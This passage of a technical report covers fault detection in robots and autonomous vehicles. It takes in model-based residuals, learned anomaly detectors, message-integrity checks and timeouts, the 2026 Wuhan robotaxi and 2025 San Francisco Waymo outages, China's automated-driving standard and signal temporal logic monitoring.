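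Part of the model can be learned from data. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) uses an observer to estimate the force on an underwater vehicle that its physics equations do not account for. Some of this force is present even when the vehicle is healthy, because the equations describe the flow of water poorly. A statistical model trained on more than 100,000 fault-free samples predicts this usual force and the uncertainty of the prediction. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the observer's estimate and checks whether the loss of any one thruster would explain the remainder.

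In a laboratory tank, the monitor detected a complete thruster failure after about two seconds. It also identified the faulty thruster in four other runs, two of which involved only partial failures. When the researchers removed the learned part and replayed one run, the monitor raised false alarms before the fault began. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because the false alarms were about as strong as the genuine ones. But there were only five runs, and the method assumes a single fault and no strong currents.

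Parity checks are a simpler method that compares measurements that must agree if all are correct. Two speed sensors on one shaft can reveal a fault, and a third can show which one disagrees with the other two. Robots seldom carry three identical sensors, but geometry can provide the same kind of check. *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots* (2026) considers a robot with four wheels that each steer and drive separately, which gives eight readings. Only three numbers are needed to describe a rigid body's motion over flat ground: forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. That leaves five independent checks, whose residuals are zero when the geometry is exact and no wheel slips.

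The delivery robot has a smaller version of this check. Its encoders measure how fast each wheel spins, and the difference in wheel speeds gives the robot's rate of turn. A gyroscope measures the rate of turn directly, and the two values should match.

### Working out which part is at fault

The diagnostic step of locating the faulty part, which Zhao and colleagues call isolation, usually takes more than one residual. If the delivery robot's right motor is healthy and turns at 400 radians per second but its encoder reads 352, the motor equation gives a residual of 2.4 V, the same as for the cracked joint.

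The gyroscope reading distinguishes the two faults. In both cases, the encoders show the right wheel moving at 1.32 m/s and the left at 1.5 m/s, which implies a turn of 0.36 radians per second to the right. The gyroscope measures the same rate if the joint is cracked, because the robot is turning, but reads zero if the encoder is faulty, because the robot is driving straight.

Engineers call such a pattern of results a fault signature. In the table, a camera that tracks the robot's heading provides a third check.

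| Cause | Motor voltage and motor equation | Turn rates from encoders and gyroscope | Turn rates from gyroscope and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding fault | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Encoder fault | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Slip of one wheel | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Biased gyroscope | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

When a wheel slips on wet leaves, its motor still obeys the motor equation and its encoder still measures the wheel's rotation correctly, but that rotation no longer matches the robot's movement. *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* (2026) compares the two on a robot with two driven wheels by checking the headings from the encoders and the gyroscope against a camera. It warns that a turn that ends at a set encoder count may leave the robot facing the wrong way.

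The size and sign of a residual also help diagnose the fault. If the right motor's magnets lose 10% of their strength, the motor needs 8.9 A for the same load and spins faster, at about 435 radians per second. The residual is then −2.2 V instead of +2.4 V. Once the signature indicates a higher resistance, the monitor can calculate its value by rearranging the equation: (24 − 17.6) ÷ 8 = 0.8 ohm.

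Some faults cannot be detected or told apart with a robot's existing sensors. If both wheels slip equally, the encoders and the gyroscope still agree on the rate of turn, so the robot needs a separate measurement of its forward speed to detect the slip. A combination of faults can also look the same as a different single fault. For one underwater vehicle with redundant thrusters, *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) finds that no analysis of the residual can distinguish a simultaneous fault in three thrusters from a fault in the remaining one. Another sensor might make it possible to distinguish them.

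### Detectors that learn from recordings

Writing equations becomes difficult when a machine has dozens of signals that affect one another. A learned detector finds the relationships in recorded data.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. Engineers train it only on recordings from healthy hardware. It learns, for example, that high current usually goes with low speed, and it rebuilds such combinations accurately. It rebuilds unfamiliar combinations with larger errors, and the monitor raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

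Sequence models process readings in order, so they can use how a signal changes over time. This helps because a single reading is often ambiguous, which is why the fault detector in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) takes a history of readings. The detector is also a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to name the fault. Its labels come from a simulator, where the researchers know which joint they disabled.

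Four recent studies tested learned detectors on recordings from real machines:

- Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, trained autoencoders on the normal gait of a four-legged robot and tested them on data from the robot with a front leg missing. Their full dataset has 170 trials.
- Khushiyant compared an autoencoder with other methods on 18 drone flights. Each test used a flight that the detector had not seen in training.
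- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, combined several neural networks to find engine and control-surface faults in small fixed-wing aircraft. They also held out whole flights for testing.
- Sarker and colleagues cut between 5% and 20% off the propeller blades of a six-rotor drone and trained a classifier to estimate the damage to each rotor.

| Study | Faults detected | False alarms | Delay |
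|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart-Height and colleagues | 99.9% of readings with the left leg missing, 96.9% with the right | 15.6% and 17.5% of healthy readings | Under two minutes, offline |
| Khushiyant, autoencoder | 80% of 1.3-second windows | 41.9% of healthy windows | Not given for this detector |
| Wang and colleagues | 90.2% of 4-second windows | About 1% of healthy windows, implied by the other scores | Not given |
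| Sarker and colleagues | Over 99% of damage estimates within one percentage point, for each rotor | Not given | Not given; 10-second windows |

The walking robot's detector found nearly all the damage, but it also raised false alarms on 15.6% of healthy readings. At 60 readings a second, that is about nine false alarms every second. The researchers chose the threshold deliberately because they considered a missed fault worse than a false alarm. The fault was also easy to detect because a missing leg is a drastic change, and the detector may have responded partly to the special three-legged gait the damaged robot was using.

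The chipped blades in Khushiyant's study were much harder to detect. The sequence model performed worst, flagging 71.3% of healthy windows to catch 80% of the damaged ones. It had only about 800 windows to learn from in each round. The best method was a statistical test that compares each window with a model of healthy flight and with a separate model of damage to each motor. It flagged 20.4% of healthy windows, or about 1,100 an hour. Elsewhere, the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 5% with 81% to 93% of damage detected, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

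A majority vote over each whole flight did better, identifying all twelve damaged flights and misclassifying one of the six healthy ones. A result that requires data from the whole flight is useful for maintenance but comes too late to prevent a crash.

Of the four detectors, the aircraft one has the most convincing balance between catching faults and avoiding false alarms. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but their recall, accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms) imply that about 1% of healthy windows trigger an alarm. With a new window every half second, that is still around 90 false alarms an hour. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare faults are. The evidence comes from a small dataset called ALFA, which *UAV-SEAD* (2026) reports as 47 flights totalling about 79 minutes. Many of its faults are complete engine failures.

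The classifier for cut blades scored highest, but its test was the weakest. Sarker and colleagues cut their recordings into overlapping windows and divided these at random between training and testing, so a test window could share much of its data with a training window from the same flight. They flew in calm wind and acknowledge that they still need to test kinds and degrees of damage absent from the training data. Performance can fall considerably in new conditions. An earlier classifier they review located the faulty rotor with over 99% accuracy in simulation but only 76.3% on real indoor flights.

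Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, examined 203 studies of anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles. Most of the detectors learned from real driving data, but researchers had often inserted the faults or attacks afterwards. Solaas and colleagues call for tests on vehicles on the road. Adding a constant to a recorded speed signal is a poor substitute for a faulty sensor in a moving car, because the car's controller would react to the false reading and change the other signals as well.

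### The ALADDIN guidance

Engineers can build such a detector by following the University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations*, a guide by the ALADDIN project. The project developed and tested its method on underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, but the guide is meant for robots in general.

Engineers start with a list of all sensors, synchronised recordings, a description of normal behaviour and, if possible, an analysis of how each part can fail. They clean the signals and calculate additional "virtual" ones from a physical model. For an underwater glider, one virtual signal is the buoyancy force, which depends on the vehicle's volume and the density of the water. For the delivery robot, it might be the residual of its motor equation.

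The engineers then divide the recordings into three sets. The glider project used 100,000 healthy samples for training, another 100,000 for choosing the network's settings, and 43,000 for testing, which included seven kinds of anomaly. Finally, before deployment, the engineers thin out the data and check that the detector still works, because a robot at sea may have to send its readings by satellite.

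The detector consists of three neural networks trained together on healthy data. One generates artificial readings from short codes, another turns real readings into codes, and the third distinguishes real readings from artificial ones. After training, the system scores each new reading by combining the error in its reconstruction of the reading with an error from inside the third network. Training took 51 minutes on one graphics processor. The finished detector needs little computing power, so it can run on the robot.

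The sequence of steps would suit a pavement robot well, especially the separate test set with a wide range of faults. The glider results are less transferable because gliders spend long periods in steady flight and can tolerate thinned-out data, while the delivery robot constantly brakes and turns and may have only a second or two to respond. The guide also gives no detection or false-alarm rates. For a new machine without recordings, it suggests generating data from a physical model and then adapting the detector to the real machine, so using a learned detector may not remove the need for physical equations.

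### New faults, changing loads and explanations

Autoencoders can react to faults that nobody foresaw, whereas classifiers can name a fault but may assign an unfamiliar one to a category from their training. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a vehicle-sensor detector with 99.84% accuracy, but its developers had evaluated it on only four kinds of injected fault. The motor equation can also reveal unforeseen faults, because it reacts to any defect that upsets the relation between voltage, current and speed. But it misses a dragging brake, which loads the motor as a hill would and leaves the residual at zero. An autoencoder that also receives the slope and the parcel's weight could detect that the current is too high for the conditions.

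Detectors based on equations cope better with changing loads than detectors that learn from data. The motor equation works at 12 A as well as at 8 A, even if the robot has never climbed a hill before, whereas a detector trained only on flat streets may treat the first hill as a fault. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), starting a robot's movement from a different pose caused false alarms. More varied training data would help, but according to the paper it could also make the detector less sensitive. Similarly, an unexpected current can make a healthy underwater glider appear faulty, according to *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023). Published results provide little evidence about this weakness in drones, because most tests use hovering or short flights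 in controlled conditions, according to *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026).

Equations are also easier to explain. A technician can check a residual of 2.4 V with a meter, and a safety reviewer can follow the calculation from resistance to alarm. An autoencoder produces a score whose cause may be unclear. Wang and colleagues used a language model to explain their detector's alarms. Without strict rules about evidence, its explanations scored 3.67 out of 5 for readability but only 2.33 for support from the data. It also judged whole flights less accurately than a simple numerical rule. When the researchers required it to cite specific measurements, the support score rose to 4.67. Even then, the evidence shows which signals influenced the detector but does not prove what broke.

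The two approaches work well together. Wang and colleagues feed seven physical residuals into their neural networks, and Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos use learning to correct their equations. On the delivery robot, the motor equation and the gyroscope check are fast and clear enough to trigger a stop. An autoencoder that checks for slow changes over several weeks could trigger an inspection instead, since a false alarm would take up a technician's time but not strand the robot on the pavement.

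## Detecting and handling loss of connection

A broken connection stops readings from reaching the monitor, rather than changing them as a worn motor does. The receiver therefore needs a time limit after which silence counts as a fault. It also has to detect messages that arrive old, repeated or damaged.

### What each connection carries

Inside the delivery robot, a cable carries speed commands from the navigation computer to the motor controllers and returns wheel-speed readings. If the cable breaks, the computer can no longer steer or stop the robot. A motor controller that kept following its last command would drive its wheel at 1.5 m/s until something blocked it. Each motor controller therefore needs to detect for itself when commands cease and stop its wheel.

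A radio link connects the robot to its remote operator, and the effect of losing it depends on the operator's job. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for low-speed driverless vehicles on predefined routes, distinguishes remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document for the car industry, defines remote assistance as guidance from a person who does not directly control the vehicle. A vehicle that loses remote assistance can still steer and brake, but cannot get guidance on a situation it cannot handle. A remotely driven vehicle loses its driver. The delivery robot loses a supervisor who could have stopped it when its sensors missed something.

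Radio links can also fail in only one direction. The supervisor may still receive the robot's camera images while a stop command never reaches the robot, so both ends need a connection check. The supervisor's screen should also show how old the picture is, because a frozen image of an empty pavement looks the same as a live one.

Autonomous vehicles and robots typically use their connection to cloud services, the operating company's servers, to receive map updates and trip assignments and to upload data. A robot that stores its map on board can still finish its delivery without this connection, but it will not receive updates about new street closures. Losing the connection is much more serious if the robot needs the server's permission to keep moving, or if the supervisor's messages pass through the same servers. Unlike a broken cable, which affects one vehicle, a server failure can also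 affect the whole fleet at once.

### Four checks on messages

The simplest check is a heartbeat with a timeout, the longest allowed gap between messages. Ordinary data can serve as the heartbeat if it arrives at regular intervals. The program that does the safety-relevant work should send the heartbeat itself, because heartbeats from a separate program may continue after the navigation software has frozen.

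A sequence counter numbers the messages. If the receiver gets 41, 42 and 44, it has missed one, and if it gets 42 twice, one is a repeat. Counters are often short and return to zero after reaching their maximum. A four-bit counter has 16 values, so losing exactly 16 messages in a row leaves no gap in the numbering, though a timeout can catch the loss.

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the contents of a message and sends with it. Suppose the navigation computer sends the counter value 7, the speed 150 cm/s and their sum, 157. If interference flips one bit and turns 150 into 158, the receiver calculates 165, which doesn't match 157, and discards the message. A simple sum would not detect that two numbers had swapped places, so vehicle networks use a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender divides the message by a fixed pattern of bits and sends the remainder.

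To check a message's age, the receiver compares the time the sender created it with the current time, which requires synchronised clocks. Alternatively, the robot can send a number to the supervisor's station, which returns it immediately, and use its own clock to time the round trip.

| Problem | Heartbeat and timeout | Sequence counter | Checksum | Message age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message lost | Only with a very short timeout | Yes, when the next one arrives | No | No |
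| All messages stop | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the receiver keeps checking the last one |
| Messages arrive regularly but late | No | No | No | Yes |
| Message repeated | No | Yes | No | Only if the copy is too old |
| Message corrupted | No | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |

Regular but late messages are easy to overlook. A congested radio network may deliver each message two seconds late. The messages still arrive every 100 milliseconds, in the right order and undamaged, so three of the four checks raise no alarm. Meanwhile, the robot is 3 metres beyond the position shown on the supervisor's screen.

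All four checks can also pass when the content is wrong, as with the braking status that stayed at zero in the simulation by Gautham and colleagues.

### End-to-end protection in vehicle networks

CAN, a data network common in cars, adds a checksum to every message so that receivers can detect errors introduced on the wire. But the message may also pass through the memory of several computers and through a gateway, which copies data from one network to another. If a bit of the message flips in the gateway's memory, the gateway sends the wrong value with a new, valid network checksum.

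End-to-end protection covers a message's whole route from the sending application to the receiving application. The sender adds a counter and a checksum to the message, and the receiver checks them. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that develops standards for vehicle software, defines several versions of this scheme. The checksum calculation also includes an identification number that the sender and receiver share for each kind of message, so if a gateway delivers a steering message where the receiver expects a braking message, the checksum will usually be wrong.

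One version for short messages adds an 8-bit checksum and a 4-bit counter, while one for longer messages adds a 32-bit checksum and a 16-bit counter. A thoroughly scrambled message has a 1 in 256 chance of passing an 8-bit check and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a 32-bit one. The shorter check can be enough when the network's own checksum has already filtered out most of the damaged messages.

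The receiver can consider its checks of the last several messages together, so that one bad message does not disable the brakes. It may use the last good value until another good message arrives. If a steering command arrives every 10 milliseconds and the receiver tolerates three bad ones, the steering acts on an outdated command for a few hundredths of a second.

This protection is meant for accidental errors. An attacker who knows the scheme can calculate a valid checksum for a forged message, so protecting against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key.

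### Deadline and liveliness in ROS 2

Many robots use ROS 2, open-source middleware that passes messages between a robot's programs, called nodes. A node publishes messages on a named topic, such as wheel speed, and other nodes subscribe to it. Engineers can set timing requirements for each topic.

The deadline setting is the longest acceptable gap between messages. If the navigation node sets it to 100 milliseconds for wheel speed, ROS 2 notifies the node whenever a longer gap occurs. This works for data that should arrive continuously, but not for data from a node that publishes only when it detects an obstacle, because a long gap may mean that the path is clear.

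For such a node, engineers can use the liveliness setting, which checks that the publisher is still active by requiring it to renew its status within a set period, called the lease duration. In automatic mode the middleware handles the renewal, so a node whose main loop has frozen may still count as alive. In manual mode the node's own code has to renew it. If engineers put the renewal call at the end of the loop that searches for obstacles, a frozen loop triggers a notification once the lease expires. Another setting, lifespan, discards messages that are too old.

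The deadline and lease duration are unlimited by default, so a robot with these settings gets no timing alarms. If a subscriber requires a message every 50 milliseconds and the publisher offers one only every 100, ROS 2 does not connect them and no messages get through. Even with correct settings, the middleware only sends a notification, and engineers have to write the code that slows or stops the robot.

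### Choosing a timeout

Suppose a car receives a heartbeat from its remote operator every 100 milliseconds and raises an alarm after five consecutive misses. The alarm comes about 0.5 seconds after the last heartbeat. At 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, the car covers 7.5 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs another 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop, which makes 45 metres in total.

An alarm after only two misses would shorten this distance by 4.5 metres, but it would also cause many more false alarms. Suppose the radio link loses 1% of heartbeats, independently of one another. The chance of losing a given five in a row is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in 10 billion. The car receives 36,000 heartbeats an hour, so it would have about four false alarms per million hours with an alarm after five misses, compared with about four per hour with an alarm after two.

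The figure of four per million hours is far too optimistic for a real radio link, because the causes of lost messages tend to last. A car may drive through an underpass, pass behind a lorry that blocks the signal, or switch from one mast to the next. When one heartbeat is lost, the next is therefore more likely to be lost too.

If the average loss is still 1%, but the chance of losing a heartbeat rises to 50% after the previous one is lost, a burst of losses begins about 180 times an hour. One in 16 bursts lasts at least five heartbeats, which gives about 11 false alarms an hour. If the same 1% came entirely as one-second interruptions, there would be 36 false alarms an hour, ten million times as many as when losses are independent.

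The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a timeout. Engineers need to record how long the gaps last on the routes the machine will use. They can add a second radio link through another network provider, but both links may still fail together if they depend on the same power supply or server.

The right timeout also depends on what the link carries. For a remote driver, half a second without a connection is a long time. A car that drives itself and only occasionally needs remote advice can tolerate a longer gap, and a short timeout could be dangerous if it made the car brake hard at every underpass. The delivery robot could wait two seconds for its supervisor's heartbeat, during which it travels 3 metres. Its motor controllers, however, should react within a few hundredths of a second if the navigation computer stops sending commands.

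### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China. Traffic police began receiving emergency calls at around 9 p.m., according to EVMagz. A traffic police officer estimated that at least 100 vehicles were affected (Reuters, 2026), while 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the cars did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police said nobody was injured, but Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that other vehicles had rear-ended stopped taxis.

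Passengers had very different experiences. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger said that the car jerked as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault, that the passenger should stay inside and that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and left through a door that opened normally.

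Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times but the system ended each call, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Getting an answer from the customer service number took more than 20 calls. The same outlet's July article describes a passenger who spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police helped.

Wuhan's police said that the preliminary cause was a system failure and that the investigation was continuing. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings. On 5 September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and did not mention any published findings.

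The more specific explanations come from other people:

- Apollo Go's customer service staff told passengers and local media that there was a network problem.
- Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested either a fault in cloud communication or a weakness in the system's algorithms, which then triggered a "safe stop".
- The July article from 凤凰网科技 states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped where they were, but names no source for this.

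A lost cloud connection could explain why so many cars stopped on the same evening, but so could a faulty software update or a wrong command from a working server. The cars' records should help investigators distinguish these causes. A lost connection would show up as heartbeats ending at about the same time in many cars, followed by timeouts, whereas with a wrong command, messages would have arrived normally until the cars stopped.

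If the press explanation is correct, the cars did detect the lost connection, and the danger came from how they responded. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable for one car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous when dozens of cars do it on fast roads. Analysts cited by TechNode said the stopping mechanism might not have taken account of how a large-scale failure would affect traffic. The outage also led to many calls for help at once, which may be why some passengers could not get through.

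According to Internet Info Agency, passengers also reported that the app still showed their trips as proceeding normally. The app may have been displaying the last status it had received. If so, it could have checked the age of that status and shown a warning instead.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. San Vicente (2026) reported in July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China had suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months, which affected other operators too. In early August, people in three outlying districts of Wuhan could order Apollo Go cars again.

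### The San Francisco blackout

An industry insider quoted in the Chinese press compared the Wuhan incident with one in San Francisco three months earlier, when robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo blocked junctions during a power cut. But Waymo said its cars were waiting for answers from people who had too many requests to handle.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirmation requests rose sharply and a backlog formed.

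Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to its depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

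Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of requiring outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it overstates the number of cars waiting at dark signals.

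SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. The authority also counted at least 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that directly hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

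Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. Its US fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the blackout, or about 36 per assistant if all 70 were working at once.

A small excess of requests can create long waits. Suppose 70 assistants each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total, and the cars send 160. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 20 minutes 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait almost three minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why a team large enough for an ordinary day can fall behind quickly. Like lost heartbeats, requests cannot be assumed to arrive independently, because a power cut makes many cars ask the same question at once.

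The waiting cars can then make the problem worse. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, the assistants may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

### Criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. In his view, the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

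Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, criticised the lack of reserve staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she argued that remote operators are there to help when the automated system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both said that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

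Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and was now adapting them to its current scale. It has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, the company apologised for the disruption and said it had not paused the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

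The timeline gives Koopman's criticism some support. By Waymo's own account, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The city's emergency management director said at the hearing that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately, which would make the delay longer. Waymo's new alert addresses this weakness by monitoring the whole fleet for a pattern that no single car can detect.

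Reducing the number of requests is harder to assess because Waymo did not say, in its blog post or its answer to the regulator, how often the assistants disagreed with the cars. If assistants almost always confirmed what a car already planned to do, their answers added delay and little safety, but if they often corrected the car, fewer requests could mean more mistakes at dark junctions.

Waymo told the regulator that the blackout had revealed no safety or reliability problem that required new rules. Later, in April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles tightened the state's rules by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports. During the blackout, city staff made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line, and one caller waited 53 minutes.

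### China's mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operational design domain. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automatic parking. Robotaxis fall within this scope, but pavement delivery robots would need other rules.

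The final text includes requirements for remote assistance, as TechNode reported. According to EVMagz, an earlier draft expressly permitted this for Level 4 vehicles, for example from a robotaxi control centre.

According to the July article from 凤凰网科技, the draft submitted for approval in June required a system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed, and did not allow it to leave the problem to the remote assistants. This is the closest available description of the rule on failed communication, but it is weak evidence for the exact legal duty because it is a press paraphrase of a draft. A manufacturer would need to work from the clause in the issued standard.

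A requirement like this would be directly relevant to both incidents, because a robotaxi would need a safe response to a lost cloud connection and to an assistant who does not answer. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as "reasonable", particularly whether a car may simply stop in its lane.

Tests on a single car would also not show what happens when a hundred cars lose the same server. Local rules on staffing and recovery can help with such failures. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, lists new measures in Shanghai for test and demonstration vehicles. The measures require an operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, which the authorities may relax to one for every three.

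## Checking behaviour against rules and predictions

A behaviour monitor compares what a machine does with a written rule, a calculated safe distance or a prediction. It can therefore react when a delivery robot drives into a queue at a bus stop, even if every part of the robot is working.

### One rule in signal temporal logic

Runtime verification checks a running system, or recordings of it, against a formally written rule. Unlike model checking, it covers only what the machine actually does, but it works on the real machine and software.

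Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. Suppose the rule for the delivery robot is that after an obstacle appears within 2 m, speed falls below 0.2 m/s within 1 s. With d for the distance to the obstacle and v for the speed, this becomes:

G( d < 2 → F[0,1] v < 0.2 )

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,1] means "at some moment in the next second".

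A yes-or-no check cannot distinguish a robot that barely kept the rule from one that kept it easily. STL therefore also defines a robustness value, which gives the margin. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that calculates it from a few simple operations:

- For v < 0.2, the margin is 0.2 − v.
- For F, the monitor takes the largest margin in the time window, because one good moment is enough.
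- For G, it takes the smallest, because one bad moment breaks the rule.
- For "if A then B", it takes the larger of B's margin and the negative of A's, because the rule also holds when A is false.

A positive result means the machine kept the rule, and a negative result means it broke the rule. A result of zero is inconclusive, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

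Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s when a child steps out 1.8 m ahead. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, then slows at 1.5 m/s² on a dry pavement or 1.2 m/s² on wet leaves.

| Seconds after the child appears | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on dry pavement (m/s) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Margin, 0.2 − v | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.85 | −0.55 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
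| Speed on wet leaves (m/s) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Margin, 0.2 − v | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.16 |

The robot keeps the rule on dry pavement, with a robustness of +0.05, and breaks it on leaves, with −0.16. The margin on dry pavement is small, and with brakes only 5% weaker the robot would have broken the rule there too. From its usual speed of 1.5 m/s, it would still be moving at 0.45 m/s after one second, even on dry pavement. Its engineers would have to improve the brakes, lower the speed or relax the rule.

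### Reading the robustness value

The robustness value can mislead when a rule combines different quantities. If the robot doesn't brake at all, its speed margin is −1.0, but the robustness at the moment the child appears is only −0.2. This is because the child is 0.2 m inside the 2 m limit, and the smallest change that would have satisfied the rule is moving the child slightly farther away. The calculation also compares metres with metres per second. Yamaguchi and colleagues offer a variant of STL that separates inputs, such as the distance to an obstacle, from outputs, such as speed. This variant holds the inputs fixed and gives −1.0, the figure an engineer needs to judge the brakes.

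The same variant also identifies cases where the system satisfied the rule only because no obstacle triggered it. On a day when no obstacle comes within 5 m, the ordinary robustness is +3, far higher than the +0.05 from a real emergency stop. A safety case that cites a month without violations therefore also needs to state how often an obstacle triggered the rule.

Timing is a bigger problem for a monitor on the robot. The rule allows one second, so the library gives no verdict until that second is over. By then a robot that has not braked has covered 1.2 of the 1.8 metres. It needs another 0.84 metres to react and stop, but only 0.6 metres remain.

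Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, addressed this by defining robustness for incomplete recordings, so their monitor can give the range of robustness values still possible. If it also has a model of the brakes, it can reach a verdict sooner. On the wet leaves, the robot is still moving at 0.84 m/s after 0.6 seconds. Even with dry-pavement braking, it could slow only to 0.24 m/s by the deadline, so the monitor can raise the alarm 0.4 seconds early.

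Rules can also help locate a fault. Yamaguchi and colleagues simulated a Toyota service robot that had to stay more than 0.3 m from every obstacle. They also set separate rules for its perception, planning and control software. When they made the planner produce bad waypoints, the robot hit a desk. The planning rule was violated before the rule for the whole robot, and the perception and control rules were not violated. But the experiment took the robot's and obstacles' true positions from the simulator, and a robot in a real building doesn't have that information.

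### Turning driving law into checks

Road rules are an obvious source of requirements, but they were written for people. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, translated parts of the UK Highway Code into checks that a computer can run. One rule is that drivers should not get too close to a vehicle they intend to overtake. The Code gives no figure for "too close", so the researchers had to choose one. They required the car's distance to the vehicle ahead to exceed its thinking distance plus its braking distance when the car crosses the centre line.

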